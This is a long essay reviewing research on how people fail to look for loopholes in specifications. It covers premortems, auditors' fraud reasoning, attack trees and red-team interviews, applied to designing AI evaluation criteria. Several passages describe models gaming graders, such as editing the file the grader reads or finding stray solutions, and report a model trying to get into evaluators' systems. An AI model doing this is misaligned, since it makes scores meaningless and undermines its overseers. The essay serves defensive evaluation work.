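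It is less clear whether finding a fault makes testers look for more. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman found that errors in the program made the bias worse in some conditions, but the later review lists the presence or absence of errors among the things that may reduce it. On this evidence, a team shouldn't count on finding one loophole to prompt a proper search for others.

### When the number becomes the goal

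Testers know that a program and its specification are different things, but people who work with a metric sometimes confuse it with the quality it stands for. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. For example, a manager who is supposed to improve customer satisfaction may come to treat the survey score as if it were customer satisfaction.

The term "surrogation" comes from Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*. In two experiments, they found surrogation was strongest when they paid people on a single measure of a strategic goal, and weaker when the pay depended on several measures of that goal.

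Choi and colleagues found that people kept treating a measure as the goal after the incentive was removed, and even when the incentives were changed so that maximising the measure lost them money. This suggests that wanting a bonus doesn't fully explain the behaviour. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that managers do this when a measure is present but no pay is attached to it. It also found support for the theory that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two separate.

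The same objection applies more strongly to *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019). Akinyele recruited 80 people online to play the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine new ways of treating the water, which saved different amounts of money and left behind different numbers of microorganisms, all within the acceptable range. A consultant had warned that the options might lower water quality. Half the participants received a fixed sum worth $5, and the other half received a share of the savings. Akinyele reads a higher choice on the nine-point scale as more surrogation. The fixed-pay group averaged 4.56 and the bonus group 6.98, a gap of about one standard deviation.

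That is a big effect, but the choice that counts as surrogation also pays the bonus group more. The experiment therefore can't distinguish people who forgot about clean water from people who remembered it and took the money. Either is bad for an evaluation team, because both kinds of people would leave unfixed a loophole that made results look better. But reminding people what the metric is for could help only those who forgot.

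Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid about saving money, and the other half that it was flexible and listened to warnings. The descriptions made no detectable difference. Culture may still matter, because reading a few sentences about an imaginary council is a poor substitute for years of watching what happens to colleagues who object.

Researchers have found two ways to reduce surrogation besides using several measures. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that people surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help, which surprised the researchers. The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that people surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in writing.

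If the 2013 result carries over, a workshop on what "helpfulness" means will do little for engineers who are then given a metric somebody else picked. They would need a say in which quality the evaluation is meant to measure. This partly conflicts with the earlier suggestion that a colleague with no stake in the release should look for flaws in the criterion, because that colleague may have had no part in choosing the goal. Before seeing the metric, the colleague could write down what a good result would look like to the people who will rely on it. That this would help is only a guess, since none of these experiments tested it.

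The people in the experiments were trying to pursue a strategy, and a second measure made it harder for them to mistake either one for the goal. The experiments didn't test whether using several measures also stops an AI system from exploiting a loophole. If three metrics all depend on the same faulty grader, a system can raise all three at once by exploiting that grader.

### From testers to evaluation teams

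The students' inexperience is probably the least worrying difference between these experiments and AI evaluation, since the older studies found the same bias at every level of expertise they examined. The choice of application matters more. All the Oulu students worked on MusicFone, whose domain was new to most of them, and they covered only a small part even of the consistent tests on the list. Some of them may have been too busy working out what the application did to think about how it could fail. People who write evaluations usually know their subject better, and might have more attention left for looking for failures.

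The students also never ran their tests, so they didn't get the satisfaction of breaking something, which might have encouraged them to try again. The experiment can't show that the missing tests would have found any faults, but an industrial experiment by Causevic and colleagues (2013) suggests that they might have. In that experiment, tests of behaviour that the requirements didn't mention, or implicitly ruled out, were more likely to detect defects than ordinary tests. Evaluation teams, by contrast, can often put a bad answer through the grader and see the score in seconds.

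The biggest difference from AI evaluation is that nobody in these experiments was trying to exploit gaps in the requirements. If MusicFone's requirements leave out what happens when a user moves, the fault affects only the users who move. Suppose instead that a grader gives full marks to one kind of worthless answer, which honest attempts produce once in 10,000 tries. A team could reasonably ignore a fault that rare in an ordinary program. But a system trained on the grader's scores may learn to produce that answer every time, so the tests an evaluation team doesn't think of do far more harm.

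Writing an inconsistent test is also different from attacking the requirements. The student who tested the trip planner with a moving user was filling a gap in the requirements, in line with their intent. Adversarial thinking is odder, because it means looking for a way to meet the requirements to the letter and still ruin the trip. Nobody measured how often the students thought of that. If people seldom go beyond a specification even when they are trying to help, they probably try to defeat it even less often.

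## Trials of exercises that ask people to imagine failure

If people seldom go beyond a specification on their own, a team can run an exercise that pushes them to. Managers, auditors and security engineers have devised several such exercises, and researchers have tested many of them. The results are easy to misread because some trials measured how confident people felt about a plan, some measured how many problems people listed, and a few measured whether the plan improved.

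An evaluation team needs specific attacks, meaning descriptions of outputs that would pass the criterion but shouldn't, precise enough for somebody to build one and run it through the grader. "An answer that cites ten invented papers would get full marks" is an attack, unlike a general doubt such as "I'm less sure about this rubric now", and the team can often find out within minutes whether it works.

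### The premortem

The best-known exercise is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Collins's *The premortem* sets out Klein's steps. The team hears the plan, then the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or office politics. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the lists run out. The manager then uses the combined list to strengthen the plan.

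EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide by contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, says the silent writing can last 20 minutes and the imagined failure should be so bad that team members would avoid each other's eyes in the street. It also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge the usual way of doing things.

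Premortems are partly a way to get people to speak up. McDermott (2023) describes a workshop at which Klein handed out an agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events, and the silence turned out to be part of the lesson. In a premortem some twenty years earlier, by contrast, McDermott had felt pressure to say something insightful to belong in the room. Once the leader has told people to assume the project has failed, explaining why it failed is a contribution, so people need less psychological safety to speak.

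Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council about premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan or delay the process. They hold their own premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and keep no written record. Keeping no record would suit an evaluation team badly, because whoever repairs the criterion needs the list of imagined failures.

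### The 30 per cent claim

Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) cites one study in support of the method, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining that a future event has already happened makes people 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for it.

According to Collins, people in the study by Mitchell and colleagues who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study did not assess the quality of the reasons, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that people identified reasons more correctly. The finding suggests that a team that normally thinks of ten ways to game a rubric might think of thirteen, but it doesn't show that any of the extra three would work.

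The stronger version has spread, including to people who build AI systems. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a design guide, repeats it, including the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) omits that word but still describes a 30% gain in the ability to identify reasons. EFCOG changes the claim to an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

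### What premortems change

Premortems do reduce confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. One group did a premortem, one listed pros and cons, one listed only cons, one wrote a critique, and one was a control group. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone.

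The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. This rise doesn't show whether the solutions were good. A good exercise might raise confidence by producing good solutions, but a team could also feel better about a rubric because it has written down some fixes, whether or not they close any loopholes.

A smaller experiment has the same limitation. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott showed 53 students an email from a university's IT department that told them to change their passwords within five days of a possible security breach. Students who imagined that this plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large (d = 0.81), but the estimate is imprecise because each group had fewer than 20 people. A second experiment with 43 students found no detectable difference in confidence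 between doing the premortem in a group and doing it alone. Keysor and colleagues write that the method led to better idea generation, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding, and leave analysis of the students' reasons and solutions to later studies.

The best trial of whether premortems find real problems is Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2017), which used a case with a known answer to compare premortems with ordinary brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. According to Collins, teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 on both.

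The premortem teams found more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project that had missed a potentially catastrophic risk, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting that risk. This is much stronger evidence than a long list or a loss of confidence, although 101 people in teams of that size make only about twenty teams. It is also unclear what helped. Klein's premortem has people write alone before anyone speaks, whereas brainstorming usually has them call out ideas. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people brainstorming in groups came up with fewer distinct ideas than people working alone. Writing alone might therefore provide some of the benefit, even if nobody imagines a failure.

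EFCOG's evidence comes from actual projects at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, where 39 premortems produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each in about three hours. EFCOG concludes that premortems are far more efficient than other techniques, but it gives no comparable figures for those techniques.

Premortems found 313 (74%) of the 425 risks that ended up in project registers. Later reviews, which went through each project activity in turn, found the rest. The 74% makes premortems look more effective than they were, because they came first and so got credit for all the obvious risks. The risks found later were about as likely to be serious as the earlier ones. This may be partly because the teams knew more by then. For an evaluation criterion, this suggests following the premortem with a line-by-line check, and perhaps repeating the premortem after the first transcripts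 come in. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, proposes a similar "midmortem" halfway through a project, but the evidence for it is feedback from 14 business students.

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a trial that measured the quality of plans, which is harder to measure than the length of a list. Working in small teams, 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech tackled six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. The cadets carried out their plans straight away, so the trial shows an effect on what people did as well as on what they said, but nobody was trying to exploit gaps in the plans.

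### Blaming a cheating model

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports the largest set of trials, with 2,345 people across three studies and a pilot. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or tried to solve anagrams. Some imagined failing and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

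The premortem lowered people's confidence, as in the earlier experiments, and led them to put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. But the researchers found no difference in whether people took action to improve their results.

An evaluation team can easily blame the model for a failure. Suppose a team imagines that its coding benchmark has failed, and everyone writes "the model cheated". That may be true, but it is likely to lead the team to write a sterner warning in the instructions or switch models, and leave the benchmark unchanged. "The model can edit the file that the grader reads" describes the same event as a flaw that somebody can fix. Kouremetis found that some models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest warning, so a team that stops at the first explanation will probably see the problem again.

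Sometimes a test exposes both worrying behaviour by the model and a mistake by the evaluators. AISI's evaluators accidentally set a task with no solution, and the model tried to get into their systems. That attempt was worrying even though the task was broken. A team would do well to record the model's behaviour separately from its own mistake, because fixing the task does not excuse the behaviour.

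There are three reasons for caution about Gandhi and colleagues' results. Blaming outside causes isn't always a bias, since someone who bets on a basketball team can't control whether its best player gets injured. The clearest contrast was with people who imagined success, and they might have been giving themselves too much credit. The participants were also individuals recruited online to think about their own results, whereas colleagues who hear each other's reasons might challenge a weak excuse.

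Still, a small change of wording would make the excuse harder to use. The leader could announce that a useless system has just got the top score without breaking any stated rule, then ask which part of the criterion allowed this. None of these trials tested that wording, but auditors have tried something similar.

### Asking how a cheat would do it

US auditing standards require auditors to identify ways a client could be committing fraud. Auditing resembles AI evaluation more closely than project planning does, because a dishonest client knows roughly what the auditors will check and arranges the accounts to pass.

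Simon (2008), in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, tested a prompt that made auditors connect warning signs to what the client's managers wanted. For example, a company might offer far more credit to several customers without setting aside more money for unpaid bills. This is slightly odd by itself, but if the managers want to extend a run of rising profits, it suggests they are booking sales to risky customers and hiding the likely losses.

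Auditors who got the prompt listed more of the relevant risks, meaning those that matched the fraud in the case, but not more risks overall. This is nearly the opposite of the 1989 finding about the number of reasons. Auditors who listed more relevant risks then chose more checks that would target the fraud, while those who listed more irrelevant risks chose more irrelevant checks. A long list can therefore do harm if a team spends its limited time following it up. Simon also asked some auditors to write down what they expected the accounts to show, but this did not make the prompt more effective.

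Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, asked audit managers to plan an audit where the risk of fraud was high. Some first considered how the client might be concealing a fraud from them, and some brainstormed in groups. A panel of fraud experts had identified which changes to the standard procedures would be effective in that case. Managers who did either exercise made more effective changes than those who did neither, and doing both was no better than doing one.

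That last result is encouraging for a busy team, because one person who asks how a system would fool the grader might do as much good as a meeting. This also fits the earlier suggestion that a colleague with no stake in the release should look for such failures.

Some evidence supports holding meetings. Carpenter (2007), in *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment*, found that audit teams produced fewer ideas overall than their members had alone, but more good ones, including some that nobody had brought to the session. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation of material frauds*, tested a premortem on auditors. Dickinson reports that the study involved 111 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms, and that the premortem did better than brainstorming on the number and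 quality of risks identified.

Shipman reports in *Study Finds Brainstorming Rules Can Lead to Real-World Success in Business Settings* that good brainstorming practice stopped helping when a team leader came in with well-known preconceptions. Klein's steps offer some protection because everyone has already written a list when the project manager reads first. But a junior engineer can still decide not to read out an awkward item, so it might be better to collect the lists.

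The analogy with fraud is imperfect because an AI system may not intend to deceive anyone. The auditors' question still works, because a system can game the criteria without intending to. The team can also read the rule that decides the score, whereas auditors have to guess at managers' goals.

### Assigned dissent

A team can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled experiments that compared structured criticism with receiving only an expert's recommendation. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which somebody builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

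In some of these experiments, participants read a critique that the researchers had prepared. These experiments test how a competent critique affects a decision, but they don't show whether a colleague assigned to write a critique will produce a competent one.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, compared groups containing a person who sincerely disagreed with groups containing a person who had been told to disagree. Sincere dissent prompted more and better solutions than any of three versions of the assigned role. Related work by Nemeth's group that year found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more support for the view they already held. People seem to discount an objection when they know the speaker is playing a part, and may become more certain because they have heard the other side and still hold their view.

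These results are weaker evidence against assigning someone to propose cheats than they seem, because the experiments measured what the rest of the group thought, and a demonstration depends less on persuading the group than an argument does. Colleagues can hear an appointed critic say that the rubric "may be open to manipulation" and do nothing about it. They can't dismiss the problem as role-play if the critic submits an empty file and it scores 80%. The critic's assignment should therefore be to produce bad outputs that pass, rather than to argue against the criterion. A team member who sincerely believes that a criterion is bad seems a better choice for the job than someone picked at random.

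### Considering the opposite

Some exercises need only one person and one question. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested the best known of these in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They showed people with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. People normally find more fault with the study that contradicts their views. Telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not reduce this bias, but telling them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite did reduce it.

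In a second experiment, people chose questions to test a guess about someone's personality, such as whether the person was an extravert. People usually choose questions that fit the guess. Prompting them to consider the opposite made their questions more balanced, but a general request to be fair again had little effect. Similarly, the students in Oulu mostly didn't write inconsistent tests, even though their teachers encouraged them to.

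The strategy of considering the opposite may work about as well with any alternative outcome, based on work by Hirt and Markman described in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. The review warns that the evidence for using the strategy in clinical reasoning is limited. In one study it cites, medical students who used a new format for presenting cases considered a wider range of diagnoses, but nobody yet knew whether their diagnoses were more accurate. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* treats the premortem as a modified version of the same strategy, which may explain why both are good at reducing confidence.

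An evaluation team might ask, "Would we accept this score if a rival's model had got it?" A team that says no has learned that it distrusts its own test and needs to find out why. The question is most useful when results arrive, because people tend to look hard for bugs behind a disappointing score but accept a flattering one.

### Exercises from security

Security engineers assume an attacker from the start, so in their exercises people describe attacks directly. Software designers often describe a system through use cases, which are short accounts of what a user does with it. A misuse case instead describes what an attacker does and which normal use that threatens. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and splits it into ways of achieving it, then keeps splitting those until each branch ends in an action a person could take. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps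 the attacker must combine.

For a coding test, the goal at the top of the tree might be "pass without fixing the bug". The next level would be CAISI's two types of cheating, getting hold of the answer and fooling the grader. The first might split into downloading a later version of the program and finding the solution in a stray file. The second might split into switching off the failing check and writing code that recognises the test inputs. The team can try each of these four methods.

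Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre compared the two methods in *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (2009). In two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants, each person worked alone on two tasks, using a different method for each. The researchers balanced the order of methods and tasks, so practice could not explain the results. People found more threats with attack trees, particularly when they had no ready-made diagram of normal use to start from.

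Participants liked the methods about equally, and how much they liked a method was unrelated to how well they did with it. This is a good reason to be wary of participant satisfaction as evidence. The experiments counted threats but did not test whether each threat would work against a real system. The advantage of attack trees when there was no diagram might matter for AI evaluation, where teams often have a rubric but no diagram of how a system is supposed to earn each mark.

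In a field study, *The Battle for New York* (2018), Rock Stevens and colleagues taught 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems, to use threat modelling, a structured way of working out who might attack a system and how. Thirty days later, 20 of them were regularly using it in their work without being reminded. After 120 days, the defences they had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealt with three weaknesses in public-facing servers.

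These outcomes are the most practical in any of the trials, but the study had no comparison group. The defenders were experienced and had time to think about their systems, so they might have found some of the same weaknesses with another method. Their organisation also let them carry out their ideas, which a team with a release next week may not be able to do. The study is stronger evidence that people will keep using such a method than that it is the best one.

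Of these exercises, Gregory Conti and James Caroland's most closely resembles gaming a criterion. In *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* (2011), they describe teaching students to think like attackers by giving them an exam, with little notice, in which they had to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. The teachers told the students that they were expected to cheat but would fail if caught.

The test was meant to measure memory, and its criterion was 100 correct digits, which the students had to produce without memorising them. Each student had to predict what the examiners would check and what they would overlook, and risked a mark on being right. A general suspicion that exams are unreliable would not have earned any marks. The evidence is weak because this was a classroom exercise with no control group and no measure of whether the students became better at finding loopholes elsewhere.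 But it does show that people will readily produce specific attacks on a test when somebody gives them permission and a way to win.

### Attacks and doubt

| Exercise | Best evidence of an effect | What a team can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Better risks and plans than brainstorming; lower confidence | Doubt and a broad list of risks, with some attacks among them |
| Asking how a cheat would do it | More relevant fraud risks and better audit plans | Specific attacks, and checks aimed at them |
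| Devil's advocate | Better decisions than with expert advice alone | Arguments, which colleagues may discount |
| Considering the opposite | Less biased judgement of evidence | Doubt about a particular score |
| Attack trees | More threats than with misuse cases | Specific attacks, not yet tried |
| Threat modelling | Working defences in New York, without a comparison group | Specific attacks and fixes, if the team has authority to act |
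| Cheating exam | A teachers' account | Specific attacks, tried against real examiners |

People produce attacks when an exercise gives them a cheat's goal and has them work out how to achieve it, whereas asking them whether the plan or their own judgement might be wrong mostly produces doubt. Doubt is still useful, because a team that is certain of its rubric won't take the time to attack it. But if there is time for only one exercise, the evidence favours starting with an attack tree or the auditors' question and then running the attacks through the grader, as in the worked review session described later. Nobody in these trials was attacking a criterion for an AI system, so the size of any benefit there is unknown.

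## What evaluation and red-team staff say in interviews

In most of those trials, somebody had set aside time for the exercise and told people to do it. Interviews give a better idea of what happens in an ordinary week, without that time or instruction. Researchers have asked product teams, red-teamers, software testers and AI ethics staff what gets in the way of looking for problems. Most interviewees were talking about attacks on a model or product, so only some of their complaints apply to writing evaluation criteria.

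### One number that people can understand

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, at organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies. They sorted what they heard into ten practices. Four are ways to evaluate: informal trials known as "vibe checks", user feedback, expert judgement, and automated tests. Three concern design: working out what to assess, choosing metrics, and making improvised methods reusable. The other three are organisational: getting colleagues to agree on what they are measuring, keeping records, and campaigning for evaluation to happen at all.

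None of the ten practices consists of attacking a criterion. Some teams did bring in red-teamers, but they did so to find requests the product couldn't handle.

People often chose metrics with an audience in mind. A data scientist working on content moderation picked the F1 score, the metric in the complaints example, because it was the easiest way to have "one number". She could have presented precision and recall separately, but she thought this wouldn't help people understand. Her audience didn't necessarily know what an F1 score was either.

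Reporting a single number may shorten meetings, but it can hide a loophole. The program that labelled every email a complaint had an F1 of about 0.974, which looks excellent. Its recall of exactly 1 looks odd, and might lead somebody to ask whether it was flagging everything. Relying on one number also makes surrogation more likely, judging by the experiments in which people were most prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure.

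Another interviewee, who worked on case-management software, held a session to settle what her colleagues meant by quality. She found they were "all talking about completely different things". They eventually chose groundedness, which means the customer's own documents support the answer. The product managers could understand it, and it was the option people were "rejecting the least". The criterion has an obvious loophole, because an answer can meet it by copying an irrelevant paragraph from the documents.

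She also asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores. She feared that they might "just ignore it if we don't like it". Without a pass mark for the metric, a red team would have had nothing to defeat. People who feel free to ignore bad scores have little reason to check whether good scores are sound.

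For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft from teams that had added language models to their products, then ran a survey that drew 332 responses, 182 of them to the part about language models. In the survey, 46.5% agreed that teams tended to choose metrics ad hoc, and 31.2% agreed that many teams relied on well-known metrics without considering whether these suited the case. One engineer said, "We just pick the ones that we are interested in".

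These percentages are people's impressions of how teams work. The researchers emailed 12,878 people and fewer than 3% replied, so the respondents may be unusually interested in evaluation or unusually frustrated with it. Ad hoc choice is also not always bad.

 

A custom metric may fit a product better than a well-known one if someone checks it. Of the respondents, 57% had developed custom metrics with colleagues and experts, and 33.8% had set up clear rubrics and scoring. One team asked a language model to assess the team's metrics, then had people review the assessment. This is fairly close to attacking a criterion, but asking the model for a bad output that passes would be a stronger test than asking for its opinion.

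Nine of the twelve product teams in the interviews used a language model for at least some of their grading, although several interviewees found such graders unreliable. Nahar and colleagues saw teams use them even to check the syntax of generated code, which added a source of loopholes for no benefit, because an ordinary program can check syntax exactly.

One Microsoft interviewee said that engineers who were used to unit tests wanted every test to pass, whereas the interviewee thought 63 failures on a benchmark were fine because they showed the system's limits. Someone with the engineers' habit will investigate the failures but not the passes, where loopholes turn up.

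### Evaluation needs a champion

Ten of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed said they had to campaign for evaluation inside their organisations. One described the work as "95% communication". A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that people working on a young project have to make the best possible case for it in the company's "internal ideas marketplace". At that stage, evaluations with users matter only so far as they advance the project.

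The incentive problem is more direct here than in the invented example of the busy engineer, because the people who need a good score to keep their funding may also be choosing the criterion, and they benefit from a loophole that raises the product's score. The designer didn't say that anybody had exploited such a loophole, though few people would be likely to volunteer that to a researcher.

Evaluators who find problems often find them too late. A data scientist said that when this happens, everybody's reaction is "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The team then has known faults that nobody will pay to fix.

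Teams can seldom tell from a bad score what to change. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had difficulty turning results into improvements, because the fault could lie in the instructions to the model, the documents it retrieved or the model itself. Loopholes in criteria should be easier to trace. If an empty answer gets full marks, the fault is in the rule or the grader, and the team usually knows where to look. But fixing the fault may lower a score that the team has already announced.

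*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to people whose job is to raise problems. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. Their co-workers were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but leaders gave the ethics staff little authority and few resources, and product launches took priority over anything that might delay them. Ethics work was also hard to express in the metrics companies used to reward people, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships it depended on.

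As a result, people who spoke up took on the risk themselves, and those from marginalised backgrounds suffered most. This complicates the theory of silence, because a pleasant team doesn't protect someone from managers outside it. Speaking up also may not achieve much. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

An evaluator who reports a loophole can at least point to a score, which is harder to dismiss than a concern about fairness. But reorganisations could do as much damage as ignoring such reports, because the one person who knows how to fool a grader may have moved to another team by the next release. Only six of van der Maden's 19 interviewees described documenting their evaluation methods for later use.

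### Letting the defenders win

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. They identified three organisational dynamics that weaken the work, which they call resistance, mediocracy and inertia.

Red-teaming meets resistance when it comes last. Eleven participants said it began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. At that point, a serious finding means expensive rework. One red-teamer at an outside firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defending blue team win because it would save a lot of trouble later.

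Another outside red-teamer had attacked a weather-prediction system. When his team got it to produce fake disaster reports, the leaders were amused and considered using the reports for promotion on social media. Then the team broke into the underlying system and paused the weather sensors. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness because it was in the system's basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

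Their mood changed when the findings became expensive. The engineer in the invented example also had more to lose from finding a loophole than from the work of searching for one. These accounts also weaken the case for handing the job to outsiders. Both red-teamers worked for outside firms and still came under pressure to go easy, perhaps because somebody was paying for the exercise and wanted it to end well. A reviewer needs to be independent of the people who would be hurt by a bad result, and having a separate employer doesn't guarantee that.

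Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One outside expert tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any term from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and each watched for their own share, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list.

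Testers who were told to look for listed words in a chatbot's output are the clearest case in the interviews of people attacking a model without questioning its criterion. A chatbot can pass such a test by expressing the same idea in different words. The testers could have shown this in minutes, but it was not their task. An engineer at an e-commerce company gave a reason for such minimal effort. The company was content to come second from bottom on safety because regulators were unlikely to single it out. Such a company has no reason to look for gaps in the regulator's list, since closing them would only make the test harder to pass.

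Closeness to the developers creates inertia. One participant said that red-teamers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs connected with the training, which is where the defenders expect them to look. Another described a manager who told the red team to use its imagination and not bother with attacks already published online, because the engineers would have fixed those. The engineers may have done so, but the instruction kept the red team from checking. An evaluation team would do better to try well-known loopholes first, such as a solution left in a stray file, and then devise new attacks.

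Knowing how a grader works makes it easier to fool, but there is also a benefit to being distant from its design. Someone who can read the grader's code but had no part in writing it might have both advantages.

Red-teamers also tended to have little standing. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and in another case the whole red team was four part-time interns. An intern seems unlikely to tell a senior engineer that the pass mark is meaningless, and the engineer seems even less likely to change it in response.

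More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and five were university researchers. Lists of politically sensitive words also reflect Chinese regulation. Late testing and minimal compliance could happen anywhere, but these interviews can't show how common they are elsewhere.

### Criteria that change once people see the outputs

Some obstacles would remain even if managers welcomed bad news. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers write criteria using a tool called EvalGen. The developers evaluated a language model that picked up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described them. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the developers edited. The developers then marked sample answers as good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that agreed with their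 marks.

Five of the nine developers changed their criteria as they went along. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and reinterpreted existing ones. Two started by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns.

People need criteria to judge outputs, but they work out those criteria by judging outputs, a problem Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

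A rule about hashtags shows how this can produce a loophole. The developers wanted no hashtags among the names, and EvalGen turned this into a check for the "#" character. One developer was happy for the model to turn "#Nike" into "Nike", so the check worked for that developer. Another didn't want names taken from hashtags at all, but an answer listing "Nike" still passed. That developer worked out exactly what the rule meant only after marking several answers.

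If drift is common, a premortem held before anyone has seen an output will miss some failures. That is a reason to repeat it once outputs arrive, as the experience at Savannah River also suggested. Teams would still need to try to cheat the criteria themselves, because ordinary outputs mostly reveal honest mistakes.

The study's most telling evidence is how the developers behaved at the end, when they could see a table of how each automatic check had judged all 100 answers. Eight of the nine typically looked at the answers a check had rejected, to see whether it had been too strict. Only one went through the table row by row to see whether the checks had missed bad answers. Nine people using one tool is a tiny sample, and the table's layout may have encouraged this behaviour. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that people who write AI criteria don't look for outputs that pass but shouldn't.

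In a separate trial, the researchers used EvalGen on a system that extracted information from doctor-patient conversations. Its three checks caught only a third of the 27 bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. On a system that wrote product descriptions, four checks caught 73% of the 49 bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. Catching more bad outputs can mean rejecting more good ones, and a team that examines only the rejections will be tempted to make its checks more lenient.

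### Learning from outputs or moving the goalposts

Changing "all" to "most" may have been reasonable, because the first version of the rule may have been too strict. But a team that wanted its own model to pass would make the same change. The developers in the study had no stake in the result, but a team with a release next week does, and it could plausibly excuse the change by saying its criteria had drifted.

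Refusing to revise criteria also causes problems. One developer twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. Shankar and colleagues compare drift in criteria to the way teachers adjust a marking scheme as they discover common errors. A fair teacher then re-marks the earlier scripts, and an evaluation team can likewise rescore every system under the new rule.

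It would also help to keep the old version of the rule and record which output prompted the change. One of van der Maden's interviewees wanted a "portfolio of records" explaining why her team had chosen its measurements, mainly to save colleagues from repeating the work. A record of the changes would also let an outsider see whether they kept favouring the same model. A team should be most suspicious of a change that loosens the rule after its own model has failed. Ideally, the person who approves the change wouldn't know which system would benefit.

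Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested how much people can foresee. They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten members of the public who had used such services to write criteria for an AI system's advice. Participants wrote their criteria after reading only the request, then revised them after reading three answers.

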